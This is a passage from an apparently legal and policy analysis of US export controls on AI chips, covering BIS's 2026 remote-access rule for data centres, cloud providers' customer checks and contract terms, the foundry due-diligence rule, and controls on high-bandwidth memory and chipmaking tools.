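An operator that continues an old rental without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This is an unusual threat in a regulation, because BIS would normally call the conduct a violation and impose a penalty. But the operator has not exported anything, and neither the use nor the user of its chips has changed since the rule took effect. BIS may have chosen the wording because it doubted that it could punish the operator under the existing definitions. It can still refuse to let the operator have new chips, which most data centres will need within a few years.

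The grace period covers operators that want to "continue" their services, so it is risky to read it as permission to expand them. An operator that was renting 800 H200s to a Chinese company in October and added another 800 in December would have trouble describing the addition as a continuation, and whoever sold it the extra chips would probably know what they were for.

Operators also disagree with BIS over whether these rentals were lawful. Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions on this "significant but contestable". The question will still matter after February, because a company that broke the rules before November could be penalised even if it now gets a licence.

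The operators can rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Wiley agrees that US export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before this rule. The operators can also cite BIS's summary, which says the rule "establishes new restrictions". These would have been unnecessary if the old ones had covered the same rentals. In May 2026 BIS had also told genuine data centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips.

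BIS's best argument would rest on the headquarters test, which since 2023 has required a licence for chips that are "for" a Chinese company. If an operator bought 10,000 B200s for a single Chinese tenant, which chose the hardware, paid in advance and had sole use of it, BIS could argue that the chips were for the tenant and that the operator owned them in name only. That argument would be strong, but it would be much weaker against a cloud provider with hundreds of customers, some of them Chinese. The opinions should protect ordinary cloud businesses that relied on them, but they do not protect anyone whose rental was a disguised sale.

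### Data centres inside the United States

The control does not cover data centres in the United States, although BIS applies it to data centres "wherever located". It applies only to an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change of use or user within a foreign country. When Nvidia delivers a server to Virginia and the owner rents it to a company in Beijing, none of the three takes place.

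The headquarters test also covers only chips sent outside the United States. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that Chinese companies can use American hardware on US soil by renting it from American cloud companies or by building their own sites through subsidiaries. Neither needs an export licence, whatever the volume, although older controls still forbid US persons from supporting weapons programmes or military intelligence without a licence.

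If the government is worried about what a Chinese company can do with a trained model, the location of the chips makes no difference, because the company can download the model as easily from Virginia as from Osaka. A Japanese operator that lost a Chinese customer to an American competitor because of the rule could fairly complain that the risk was no lower.

There is a case for treating American sites more leniently. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank cited by Rogelberg, suggested in May 2026 that Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in third countries because the US government is better able to collect intelligence at home. American courts and investigators can also reach an American provider quickly. But these advantages help only if someone is monitoring the rentals, and the remote-access rule does not require anyone to report that a Chinese company is renting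 computing power in the United States.

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group that Rogelberg cites, estimates that only about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. Some of that may have nothing to do with Chinese AI labs, since it may include computing for TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%. The estimate describes a market in which Chinese companies could rent freely in other countries, so the American share could rise if they now find it harder to rent there.

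The gap also makes it unclear whether rentals at linked sites must be counted together. If a cloud company runs data centres in Tokyo and Virginia as parts of one network and rents 500 H200s in each to a Chinese company, the Tokyo rental is below the threshold on its own but above it if Virginia is included. The definition of linked data centres is based on how the sites work together, so the cloud company should ask BIS before leaving Virginia out.

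Congress could close the gap by giving BIS power over remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed a bill to do this, the Remote Access Security Act, by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*.

### The case for the rule and the objections

The government mainly argues that the new control makes its rules consistent. BIS calls it "a logical extension" of the headquarters test. Refusing to sell a company 10,000 chips achieved little if the company could rent the same number and train the same model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes that China had used for years.

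Nvidia's Jensen Huang accepts part of this argument. According to Rogelberg, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. But he disputed the word "loophole", calling remote access "a feature of the last policy". He has a point about the history, since BIS had twice said in writing that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity. That does not show the policy was wise, and BIS was free to change it.

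Companies that built data centres relying on the old policy complain that they borrowed money and signed contracts for several years, and now have three months to get a licence. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out. Some of the delayed business may return once BIS starts to issue licences. The government also sees some of the loss as a sign that the rule is working.

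The effect on Chinese chipmakers is harder to judge. A Chinese company that cannot rent B200s abroad has more reason to buy from Huawei, and those purchases help Huawei improve. However, Beijing is already steering companies towards domestic chips, and Huawei can sell only as many as Chinese factories can make. In the short run, the rule probably takes away more computing power than Huawei can replace. The argument that the rule helps Huawei becomes stronger if Chinese production grows.

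The fixed threshold will also cover smaller orders as chips improve. If a single future rack exceeds 12,000,000, an operator will need a licence to rent out even one, although the rule is about "significant" volumes. The government may want the limit to tighten. If so, it would help operators to know that before they sign five-year contracts.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing rentals. Comments are the main way to get the text changed, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's rules from most of the procedures and court review that apply to other federal regulations.

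It is unclear who in the government will decide what to do with the comments. Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the BIS press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

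The rule is still binding, since BIS issued it under its own powers. But BIS's staff now have to interpret a text that other people drafted, and Treasury does not normally review export licences. An operator that asks whether to add its Chinese customers together may have to wait while BIS consults the drafters, with the February deadline approaching.

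## Customer checks and contract terms for cloud providers

A data centre outside the United States may need a licence, depending on who its customers are and how many chips they can use, so its operator has to know both. BIS says in the remote-access rule, which Johnson quotes, that data centres are "required to perform robust due diligence on their customers". This due diligence includes checking for direct or indirect ownership or control from countries under a US arms embargo.

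Under its general "know your customer" guidance, BIS used to let exporters take a customer's word if they saw no warning signs. Companies that only housed other firms' servers may not have thought about export controls at all, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025). By February 2026, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) was describing data centres, their customers and their suppliers as "on the front lines of national security laws".

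Some of the steps below are legal duties, while others are only sensible ways to avoid breaking the rules by accident.

| Step | Main legal text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer and its ultimate parent | Remote-access rule | Required |
| Trace owners and resellers | Remote-access rule | Required, without a fixed method |
| Ask about the intended use | May 2025 BIS guidance | Recommended |
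| Measure the computing power allotted | Remote-access rule's threshold | Necessary in practice, without a fixed method |
| Write limits into the contract | None for ordinary rentals | Good practice |
| Monitor for changes | Remote-access rule's control on changes of use | Necessary in practice, without a fixed method |
| Keep records | Part 762 of the EAR | Required for transactions under the EAR |
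| Suspend service | General Prohibition Ten | Required if continuing would mean using chips involved in a known violation; otherwise good practice |

### Identifying the customer and its owners

The provider first collects the customer's registered name, address and company number, then asks for a chart of its owners up to the ultimate parent. A registry extract shows where a company is incorporated, but the headquarters test depends on where it is run. The provider should also ask where the senior managers work and check the answer against annual reports, job advertisements and the company's website.

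A company owned by a Chinese citizen may have no parent or headquarters in China. For example, an engineer from Shanghai might own and run a company in Singapore. The provider should still ask who finances the company and who will use the chips, because BIS's due-diligence language covers control as well as ownership.

If the customer is a reseller, the provider has to repeat these checks for the reseller's clients, since the licence requirement covers indirect access. A large reseller may have hundreds of clients and be unwilling to name them all. The provider could then require it to name only its Chinese clients and any others above a set size. The provider would be relying on the reseller's own checks of the unnamed clients, so it should test a sample of those checks.

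### The 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers

In January 2024 BIS proposed much more detailed duties. Fenwick's *Latest Updates in Trade Controls for the Tech Sector* describes a requirement for US providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented servers and storage) to carry out know-your-customer checks. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of the people who controlled them or owned at least 25%, collect payment details and internet addresses, and make sure that foreign resellers ran similar checks. Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* adds that the proposal included reporting requirements and certain restrictions. One of the reports would have covered foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

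The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without finalizing the rule. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the AI reports, but not the 2021 order he had signed in his first term, which called for the identity checks. The proposed rule is not binding, but providers can still use it as a checklist.

It would also have covered data centres inside the United States, which the remote-access rule leaves out. But it would not have applied directly to a Japanese company renting out its own servers in Osaka. The two measures would have complemented each other.

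### Intended use and warning signs

The provider has reason to ask what a customer will do with the chips, because work on weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence can require a licence at any volume, while commercial recommender systems are exempt from the new threshold. Useful questions are whether the customer will train models or only run them, how large the models are, and who will use the results.

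BIS published a list of warning signs on 13 May 2025. Two examples cited by Crowell & Moring are a buyer that provides no final delivery or installation address and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the chips. BIS also told companies to look carefully at customers that began buying advanced chips only after the October 2022 controls. It asks for checks on all new customers and on cloud providers, so cloud providers face questions from their chip suppliers and also have to question their own customers.

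BIS wrote most of these warning signs for sales, but a cloud provider can adapt them. A customer renting chips has no delivery address, but it should be able to say where its engineers work and which product they are building. The provider should ask for an explanation if a two-person consultancy wants a thousand chips or if an unrelated party pays a customer's bills.

Size is another sign that a customer needs checking. According to Mayer Brown (2025), BIS said that data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of equipment containing advanced chips "merit additional scrutiny". Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can power about 980 servers, or 7,800 chips. That is ten times the number a data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A site drawing only one megawatt can therefore exceed the new threshold, and a provider that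 uses the 10-megawatt figure to decide whom to check will miss it.

The guidance is not binding, but BIS can treat an ignored warning sign as evidence of knowledge. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) reports that recent enforcement has focused more on awareness of a "high probability" of a violation and on due diligence failures.

### Counting the chips

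Once the provider knows which customers are Chinese, it needs a running total of the chips they can use at the same moment. Suppose it has rented 400 H200s to one Chinese company and 300 to another at linked sites:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 aggregate TPP

If BIS adds the customers' totals together, which is the cautious assumption, the provider would have 917,600 left before reaching the threshold of 12,000,000. It could then rent out either another 57 H200s or another 25 B200s without a licence.

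Many cloud systems add servers automatically when a customer's workload grows. A monthly invoice would reveal a breach too late, so the provider needs a technical limit that stops the system from assigning more chips than allowed. The limit should apply to the customer's whole corporate group and every linked site. Spare servers that a customer can switch on without asking should also count toward it.

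### What the contract should say

The standard terms of large American cloud companies cover part of this. The Amazon Web Services customer agreement requires both sides to follow US export law. Customers also promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on a restricted-party list such as the Entity List. Before the remote-access rule, the wording of this promise did not cover where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. Most Chinese companies are not on any such list, so they could sign truthfully.

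Google Cloud's terms forbid customers to resell its services or to use them in breach of export control laws. They also bar customers from creating several accounts that act as one to avoid fees or get around usage limits. Google probably wrote this clause to protect its revenue and capacity, but the clause is also useful against a customer that splits an order to stay below the export threshold. Google can also suspend service immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it to.

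A provider with large Chinese customers needs more specific terms:

- The customer states where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, and gives notice before either changes.
- The contract sets a maximum number of chips of each type that the customer's whole group can use at once.
- The customer may not resell or share access without consent, and resellers must put the same terms in their clients' contracts.
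- The customer describes the permitted use and asks before changing it.
- The provider may request evidence and pass it to BIS.
- The provider may reduce or suspend service without paying compensation if the customer does not resolve a warning sign or BIS refuses a licence.

The fifth term could conflict with China's Data Security Law, which forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval. Before service starts, the provider should collect the evidence it needs, and it should keep its copy outside China.

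These terms let the provider act, but they do not shift its legal duties onto the customer. If the provider knows that a customer's written statement is false, having that statement weakens the provider's legal position.

Contracts should also allow for changes in the law. A provider with a five-year contract that has no clause for new legal requirements could have to breach either the contract or export law. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that, if the bill becomes law, BIS could directly regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Freshfields advise data-centre companies to consider the bill's effect on their technical systems, customer checks and commercial arrangements.

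### Monitoring, records and suspension

After service starts, the provider should watch for a new owner, a sudden request for more chips, payments from a new source or a change in who logs in. Login location by itself is weak evidence of whether a customer is Chinese, because a French company's engineer may be visiting Shanghai and a Chinese company's engineers may all work in Singapore. But if a customer said that all its staff were in Paris and every login comes from Shenzhen, the provider should ask why.

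Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep records of transactions under the regulations for five years. This may not cover rentals below the threshold, which BIS does not treat as exports or transfers, but providers should keep those records anyway as evidence that they stayed below it. In *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access*, Wise (2026) expects cloud companies to need documentation for individual transactions. Morgan Lewis reports that a bill in Congress would double the time the government has to bring a case, so keeping records for ten years would be safer than five.

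Crowell & Moring advises companies to investigate and resolve any warning sign before they proceed. If the service is already running, the provider can first refuse to supply additional chips and set a short deadline for an answer. A longer deadline gives the customer more time to copy a model, and copying a one-terabyte model over a ten-gigabit connection takes only about 13 minutes.

General Prohibition Ten of the EAR forbids anyone to sell, store, use or service an item while knowing of a violation connected with it. A provider that learns of a violation may therefore need BIS's permission to use the same chips for anyone else, even after it cuts off the customer.

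### A reseller with an unnamed client

Suppose a reseller in Singapore asks a provider near Tokyo for 1,000 H200s for a year, on behalf of a client it will not name. The provider has no Chinese customers. The rental comes to 15,832,000 aggregate TPP, so it needs a licence if the client is Chinese and will use the chips for anything other than recommender systems.

The reseller may have an honest reason for withholding the client's name, such as fear that the provider will approach the client directly. The provider can sign a confidentiality agreement, promise not to solicit the client and share the name only with its compliance staff. It should not accept a certificate saying only that the client "is not Chinese", because it cannot check that claim without knowing who the client is.

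Once the provider has the client's name, it asks for the client's ownership chart, headquarters location, planned use and source of payment, and for a list of anyone else who will have access. It records the answers, the documents it checked, the total processing performance (TPP) calculation, and who made the decision and why.

| What the provider finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| A French drug company will use the chips itself | Rent them, with a ban on resale |
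| The client's ultimate parent is in Hangzhou and it will train a language model | Get a licence first, or offer at most 757 chips |
| The same client will only run a shop's product recommendations | Rent them if the client can document the use and keep it separate |
| The client is three months old and a third company is paying | Wait for an explanation of its owners and funding, and refuse if none is convincing |
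| The reseller still will not name the client | Refuse |

The provider would be unwise to offer the unnamed client 757 chips, even though that number would be below the threshold if the client were Chinese. The client could be working for a weapons programme, for which there is no minimum volume. It could also be a company that later rents more chips from the same provider under its own name.

### Conditions for approved data centres

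BIS has set stricter checks for operators that want easier access to chips. Under the Data Center Validated End User programme, which began in October 2024, BIS approves a data centre in advance. Suppliers can then ship to it without applying for a licence each time (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Data centres in China and other arms-embargoed countries cannot join.

*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) requires applicants to name their current and potential customers, unless the law or exceptional circumstances prevent this, and to disclose any links with organisations on US restriction lists. Applicants must also submit plans for physical security, cybersecurity, staff vetting, activity logs and tenants' access, and describe how much computing power each use requires. The host country's government must assure the US government that operators will use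 the technology safely.

Approved operators accept inspections by US officials. Every six months they report their stock of chips, when the chips arrived and who received them, how they are using the computing power, and who their customers are. These reports let BIS look for discrepancies without waiting for a tip. BIS can also require an operator to promise not to supply computing power above set limits to companies or countries of concern. An ordinary provider under the remote-access rule does not have to send such reports.

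In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule, which favoured 18 allies, split the programme in two. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies from the United States and these allies could get a universal authorisation for sites in most of the world, while companies from most other countries could get an authorisation that covered a single country. Holders of a universal authorisation could place no more than 25% of their AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 allies, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. American holders also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

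In the August 2026 text, reproduced by CustomsMobile, BIS still allowed approved operators to rent out computing power for inference. It promised not to prohibit this unless it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. The remote-access rule does not distinguish between training and inference, and it does not restrict sites in the United States. Because BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November, an applicant should ask which of the 2025 conditions still apply before designing a site around them.

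Washington has attached conditions to individual deals involving the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At a TPP of 60,000 per chip, each allowance equals 175 times the remote-access threshold. Commerce said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but did not publish the detailed terms.

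More is public about who runs the sites. Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in 2024 came with a binding security agreement that the companies negotiated with the US and UAE governments, and G42 reportedly agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. When the two governments announced a large AI campus in May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would operate the data centres. Washington can easily investigate an American operator, but the operator still has to find out who its customers are.

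### Ways around the checks

Shell companies are the hardest problem, because some countries' registries do not show who really owns a business. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says Huawei could have used third parties to buy chips or rent overseas data centres. A provider is more likely to notice a shell company if it checks who pays and who logs in, as well as who signed the contract.

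Chip factories face a similar problem with customers that act as fronts. *Moolenaar AI Chipmaker End User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes*, from the House Select Committee on China, describes how BIS responded by listing vetted customers and keeping the licence requirement for sales to all others. Cloud providers have no such list, so each has to judge its own customers.

Resale weakens the checks at every step, because each company relies on what the next one tells it. A ban on further resale is easier to enforce than a promise to check every later customer. A customer that splits its use across several accounts is easier to catch if they are all with one provider, because the accounts may share a payment method, login keys or stored data. A provider normally cannot see the customer's accounts with its competitors.

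### Privacy and cost

Customers may object to handing over ownership records and having a provider watch their work, especially if BIS can ask for the results. However, most of the checks, such as establishing who the customer is and how many chips it has, do not require the provider to read the customer's data. The recommender exception is harder to check because it depends on what the chips are used for, so a customer that wants to use it may reasonably have to reveal more.

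Providers might also turn away anyone with a Chinese name or passport. BIS's test depends on where a company and its parent are headquartered, so such a policy would exclude many lawful customers and could break local discrimination law. Written criteria help prevent this.

The cost matters most to small providers, which cannot spread a compliance officer's salary over thousands of customers. But a provider with fewer than 758 H200s in total, and no stronger chips or linked sites, cannot cross the threshold and does not need an elaborate counting system. The cost is small relative to the revenue from large rentals. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, 1,000 H200s bring in about $22 million a year, so a $20,000 customer check would take less than 0.1% of that.

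## Controls on foundries, memory and chipmaking tools

A Chinese company that cannot buy or rent enough Nvidia chips can try to design its own. It needs a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, and the leading ones belong to TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. If it uses a Chinese foundry instead, that foundry needs American, Dutch and Japanese machines. The company also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes mostly from South Korea. US controls apply to the foundries, the memory and the machines.

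### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei without a licence. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. It matched one that TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a chip designer in Xiamen linked to the cryptocurrency-mining company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

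CSIS, citing government officials, reported in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies. SemiAnalysis later estimated 2.9 million, and the House Select Committee on China also puts the number in the millions. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C combines two dies, so 2 million would make 1 million processors. According to CSIS, about a quarter failed during packaging, which would leave 750,000.

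Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. No penalty had become public by the end of that year.

A foundry can fail to recognise an order like this. BIS found that contracts could forbid foundries to analyse a customer's design files, and that a chip's performance is hard to judge even with those files. Many customers also send their dies to another company, which packages one or more of them into a finished chip that the foundry may never see.

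In 2023, BIS told foundries that a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM was a warning sign. But chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the 3A090 limits. A customer could also order dies with just under 50 billion transistors each and have a packager combine them.

### The presumption about advanced chips

In January 2025 BIS stopped letting foundries and packagers rely on a customer's description of a chip. Its foundry due-diligence rule applies to logic chips made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packager wants to ship such a chip, BIS presumes that it falls under 3A090.a and was designed or marketed for data centres. The data-centre presumption rules out the licence exceptions for weaker chips and the exclusion for gaming cards.

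The rule offered three ways to rebut the presumption. One depended on who designed the chip, and the other two each depended on both who packaged it and how many transistors it had.

BIS calculates an approximate transistor count by multiplying a die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, roughly the density of TSMC's 7-nanometre process, a 300-square-millimetre die has:

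300 × 90 million = 27 billion transistors

A die with 27 billion transistors is below the basic limit of 30 billion. Two such dies in one package have 54 billion, so BIS applies the limit to the finished chip. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. BIS's explanation gives no higher figure for 2028, so 30 billion is the safe limit for that year.

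| Way to rebut the presumption | What the foundry or packager needs |
|---|---|
| Trusted designer | A designer that BIS has approved or that counts as "authorised" |
| Count by the foundry | The foundry packages the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries and attests that it is below the transistor limit |
| Count by an approved packager | A packager on BIS's list attests that the chip is below the transistor limit |

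BIS prefers transistor counts to performance figures because a foundry knows its own process and can get the other information it needs from the packager. The count is only a proxy, so if a foundry knows that a 25-billion-transistor chip exceeds the 3A090.a limits, the entry still covers the chip despite its low count.

### Approved and authorised designers

BIS started with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Sony and Taiwan's MediaTek. Others can apply, and a committee of US agencies reviews their export record, ownership, customers and ability to prevent diversion. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country cannot join, because BIS believes they could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

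Authorised status was meant as a temporary alternative for companies that BIS had not yet vetted. It covers designers headquartered in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which include many US partners, provided that neither the designer nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. Designers must also give the foundry the information it needs for its reports to BIS.

The foundry reports every quarter on the chips it makes for authorised designers if the chips fall under 3A090.a or BIS presumes that they do. The report includes the designer's details, the product names, any model numbers the foundry knows and the quantities sold. The foundry also submits a vetting form with questions such as whether a freight forwarder is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be paying too much. If the answer is yes, the foundry must resolve the matter before going ahead.

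These designers originally had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December. After that, only designers that have applied can be authorised, and only for 180 days. For example, a Japanese start-up that applies on the last day keeps its status until 29 June 2027, whether or not BIS has decided by then.

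In May 2025, Commerce said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. For a time, this left it unclear whether foundries still had to follow the foundry rule, which was published a day after the Diffusion Rule. The House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule was still in force. The committee's chairman warned that foundries might otherwise ship unpackaged advanced dies to unapproved designers outside China without making the required checks.

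### What changed in November 2026

The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 settled that question by amending the foundry rule. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, reports that BIS closed both transistor-count routes to any designer that is located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Such a designer can now rebut the presumption only by being approved or authorised.

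BIS describes the affected places as destinations that need a licence for advanced chips. A country such as Israel may therefore not be affected. Israel is in Country Group D:4, but the destination rules exclude it because it is also in A:6. An Israeli designer would need to check the amended note to 3A090.a to be sure.

| Designer and its ultimate parent | Can it be approved? | Can it be authorised? | Can it use a transistor count? |
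|---|---|---|---|
| Both in China | No | No | No, since November |
| In Singapore, with a Chinese parent | No | No | No, since November |
| Both in Malaysia | Yes | No | No, since November |
| Both in Japan | Yes | Yes, if it has applied by the end of 2026 | Yes |

The change affects far more than AI processors. Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip that TSMC makes with a 3-nanometre process, has about 19 billion transistors. Before November, a foundry or packager could clear such a chip by counting its transistors. BIS now presumes that it is a data-centre AI chip, and a transistor count can no longer rebut that presumption. BIS also reviews licence applications to ship 3A090.a chips from Taiwan to China with a presumption of denial, although it could treat phone chips more leniently.

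TSMC responded within a day by telling staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report. Chinese designers can generally still use TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. These two conditions are stricter than the presumption, which does not cover ordinary 28-nanometre chips. TSMC also wants closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including when an order comes through a subsidiary in Europe or the United States.

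The same report shows why BIS might have wanted the change. Some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, according to a person with direct knowledge of the arrangements, though Reuters could not verify them. A chip with 27 billion transistors is much less powerful than an H200, but a company could install thousands of the weaker chips.

Part of the burden falls on designers with no connection to China. Small companies without approved status were the main users of the transistor counts, 이 writes, and six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean. A simpler amendment could have barred only designers with a Chinese parent company from using the counts. BIS evidently did not trust foundries to detect such a parent behind a shell company in Singapore or Malaysia.

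### A die from a Malaysian designer

Suppose an approved packager in South Korea receives a 2-nanometre die from a designer headquartered in Malaysia. The die has 12 billion transistors, uses no HBM and is for industrial cameras. Such orders may become more common now that Malaysian designers have joined the partner network for Rapidus's 2-nanometre process, as Tan (2026) reports in *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus*.

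The packager first checks the process, which is 2 nanometres, so the presumption applies. It would not apply to a 28-nanometre chip with planar transistors. The packager then looks for the designer on BIS's approved list, but the designer is not there. The designer cannot be authorised either, because Malaysia is not in A:1 or A:5.

Until 18 November, the packager could have shipped the chip without a licence by attesting that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. It can no longer do this for a Malaysian designer, so it has to treat the camera chip as a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. Whether it needs a licence then depends on where the chip is going and who it is for.

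| Where the packager sends the finished chips | Licence? |
|---|---|
| To the designer in Malaysia | Yes |
| To a US company's own factory in Malaysia | No, with the required reports |
| To a Japanese camera maker in Osaka | No |
| To a Chinese camera maker's subsidiary in Osaka | Yes |
| To a camera maker in Shenzhen | Yes, with a presumption of denial |

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence for the case in the third row. BIS has rescinded that rule, so a Malaysian designer can sell to customers in Japan or Germany without a licence, though it may need one to get its own chips back for testing.

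The packager's location also matters. If its plant were in Penang, the foundry would probably need a licence to send it the dies. BIS kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing, but under the January 2025 rule, chips classified under 3A090.a qualify only if their designer is approved or authorised.

The packager should also find out who owns the designer. If the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the headquarters test could require a licence even for delivery to Osaka, and the designer could never be approved. If the owners are Malaysian, the designer should apply for approval and the packager should seek a licence in the meantime. If the designer is refused a place on the list, the refusal would not create a new licence requirement.

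### High-bandwidth memory

A company that gets its processor dies made also needs memory to supply them with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) does this with a stack of memory dies, connected by thousands of vertical wires and placed beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.

BIS began to control HBM sold on its own in December 2024, under 3A090.c. BIS measures "memory bandwidth density", which is a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. The control applies above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM2E stack, a type that Huawei has used, delivers about 460 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 square millimetres:

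460 ÷ 110 = 4.2

The older HBM2 is also controlled. It has a bandwidth of about 256 gigabytes per second and an area of 92 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.8. A licence exception covers some memory with a density below 3.3, under strict conditions. Because the measure divides bandwidth by area, a maker cannot avoid the control by selling more, smaller stacks.

The foreign direct product rule extends the control to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in South Korea, but memory already packaged with a processor is exempt. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis described a supply chain that used this exemption by mounting Samsung's HBM beside a cheap logic die, with solder weak enough for a Chinese buyer to remove the memory and use it elsewhere.

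The supply of HBM limits how many processors China can make because each one needs several stacks. The Ascend 910C uses eight. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei had gathered about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung and largely before the control took effect, which would be enough for about 1.6 million processors.

China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is trying to replace the imports. Stacked memory is harder to make than ordinary memory because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good and correctly bonded, about 66% of stacks work (0.95⁸). CXMT also has to get machines for etching, bonding and testing.

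BIS has tried to make those machines harder to get. In January 2025 it decided that its definition of advanced memory, based on an industry roadmap, did not match what factories produced. It raised the cell-area limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre. It also added any memory die with more than 3,000 vertical connections, a feature of HBM. These changes extended the controls to factories whose existing products had fallen just outside them.

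### Chipmaking tools

BIS controls chipmaking tools based on what they can do and which factory they are for. Some tools, such as the more advanced equipment for printing circuits and for depositing and etching thin layers, need a licence for China. Even an ordinary tool, or a replacement pump, can need a licence if the seller knows it is for a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips. For logic chips, "advanced" again starts at 16/14 nanometres. According to Squire Patton Boggs, a December 2024 licence exception allows limited exports to certain less advanced factories.

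The most important machine is the lithography scanner, which projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes scanners that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes 7-nanometre chips with older deep-ultraviolet scanners by exposing some layers several times. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the one before, so costs rise and more chips fail.

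A factory can also try to improve scanners it already owns, so the January 2025 rule controls equipment, software and technology that help an older scanner print finer features or align successive layers.

The United States needs the cooperation of the Netherlands and Japan because their companies make chipmaking tools that China could buy instead of American ones. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began to control exports of ASML's better deep-ultraviolet scanners in September 2023 and added two older models a year later. In return, the United States exempts many shipments from these countries from the direct product rules it applied to foreign tools in December 2024. South Korea and Taiwan are not exempt. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey,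 2024) explains that the rules include a stricter set for certain companies on the Entity List.

The allies' controls are narrower than the American ones. They depend mainly on the type of machine, so a Dutch or Japanese company can sometimes sell a simpler tool to a Chinese factory that an American competitor is barred from supplying. American toolmakers can fairly complain that they lose these sales without slowing the factory much. A congressional investigation found that Chinese companies spent $38 billion on tools from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese makers in 2024, and much of that trade was lawful.

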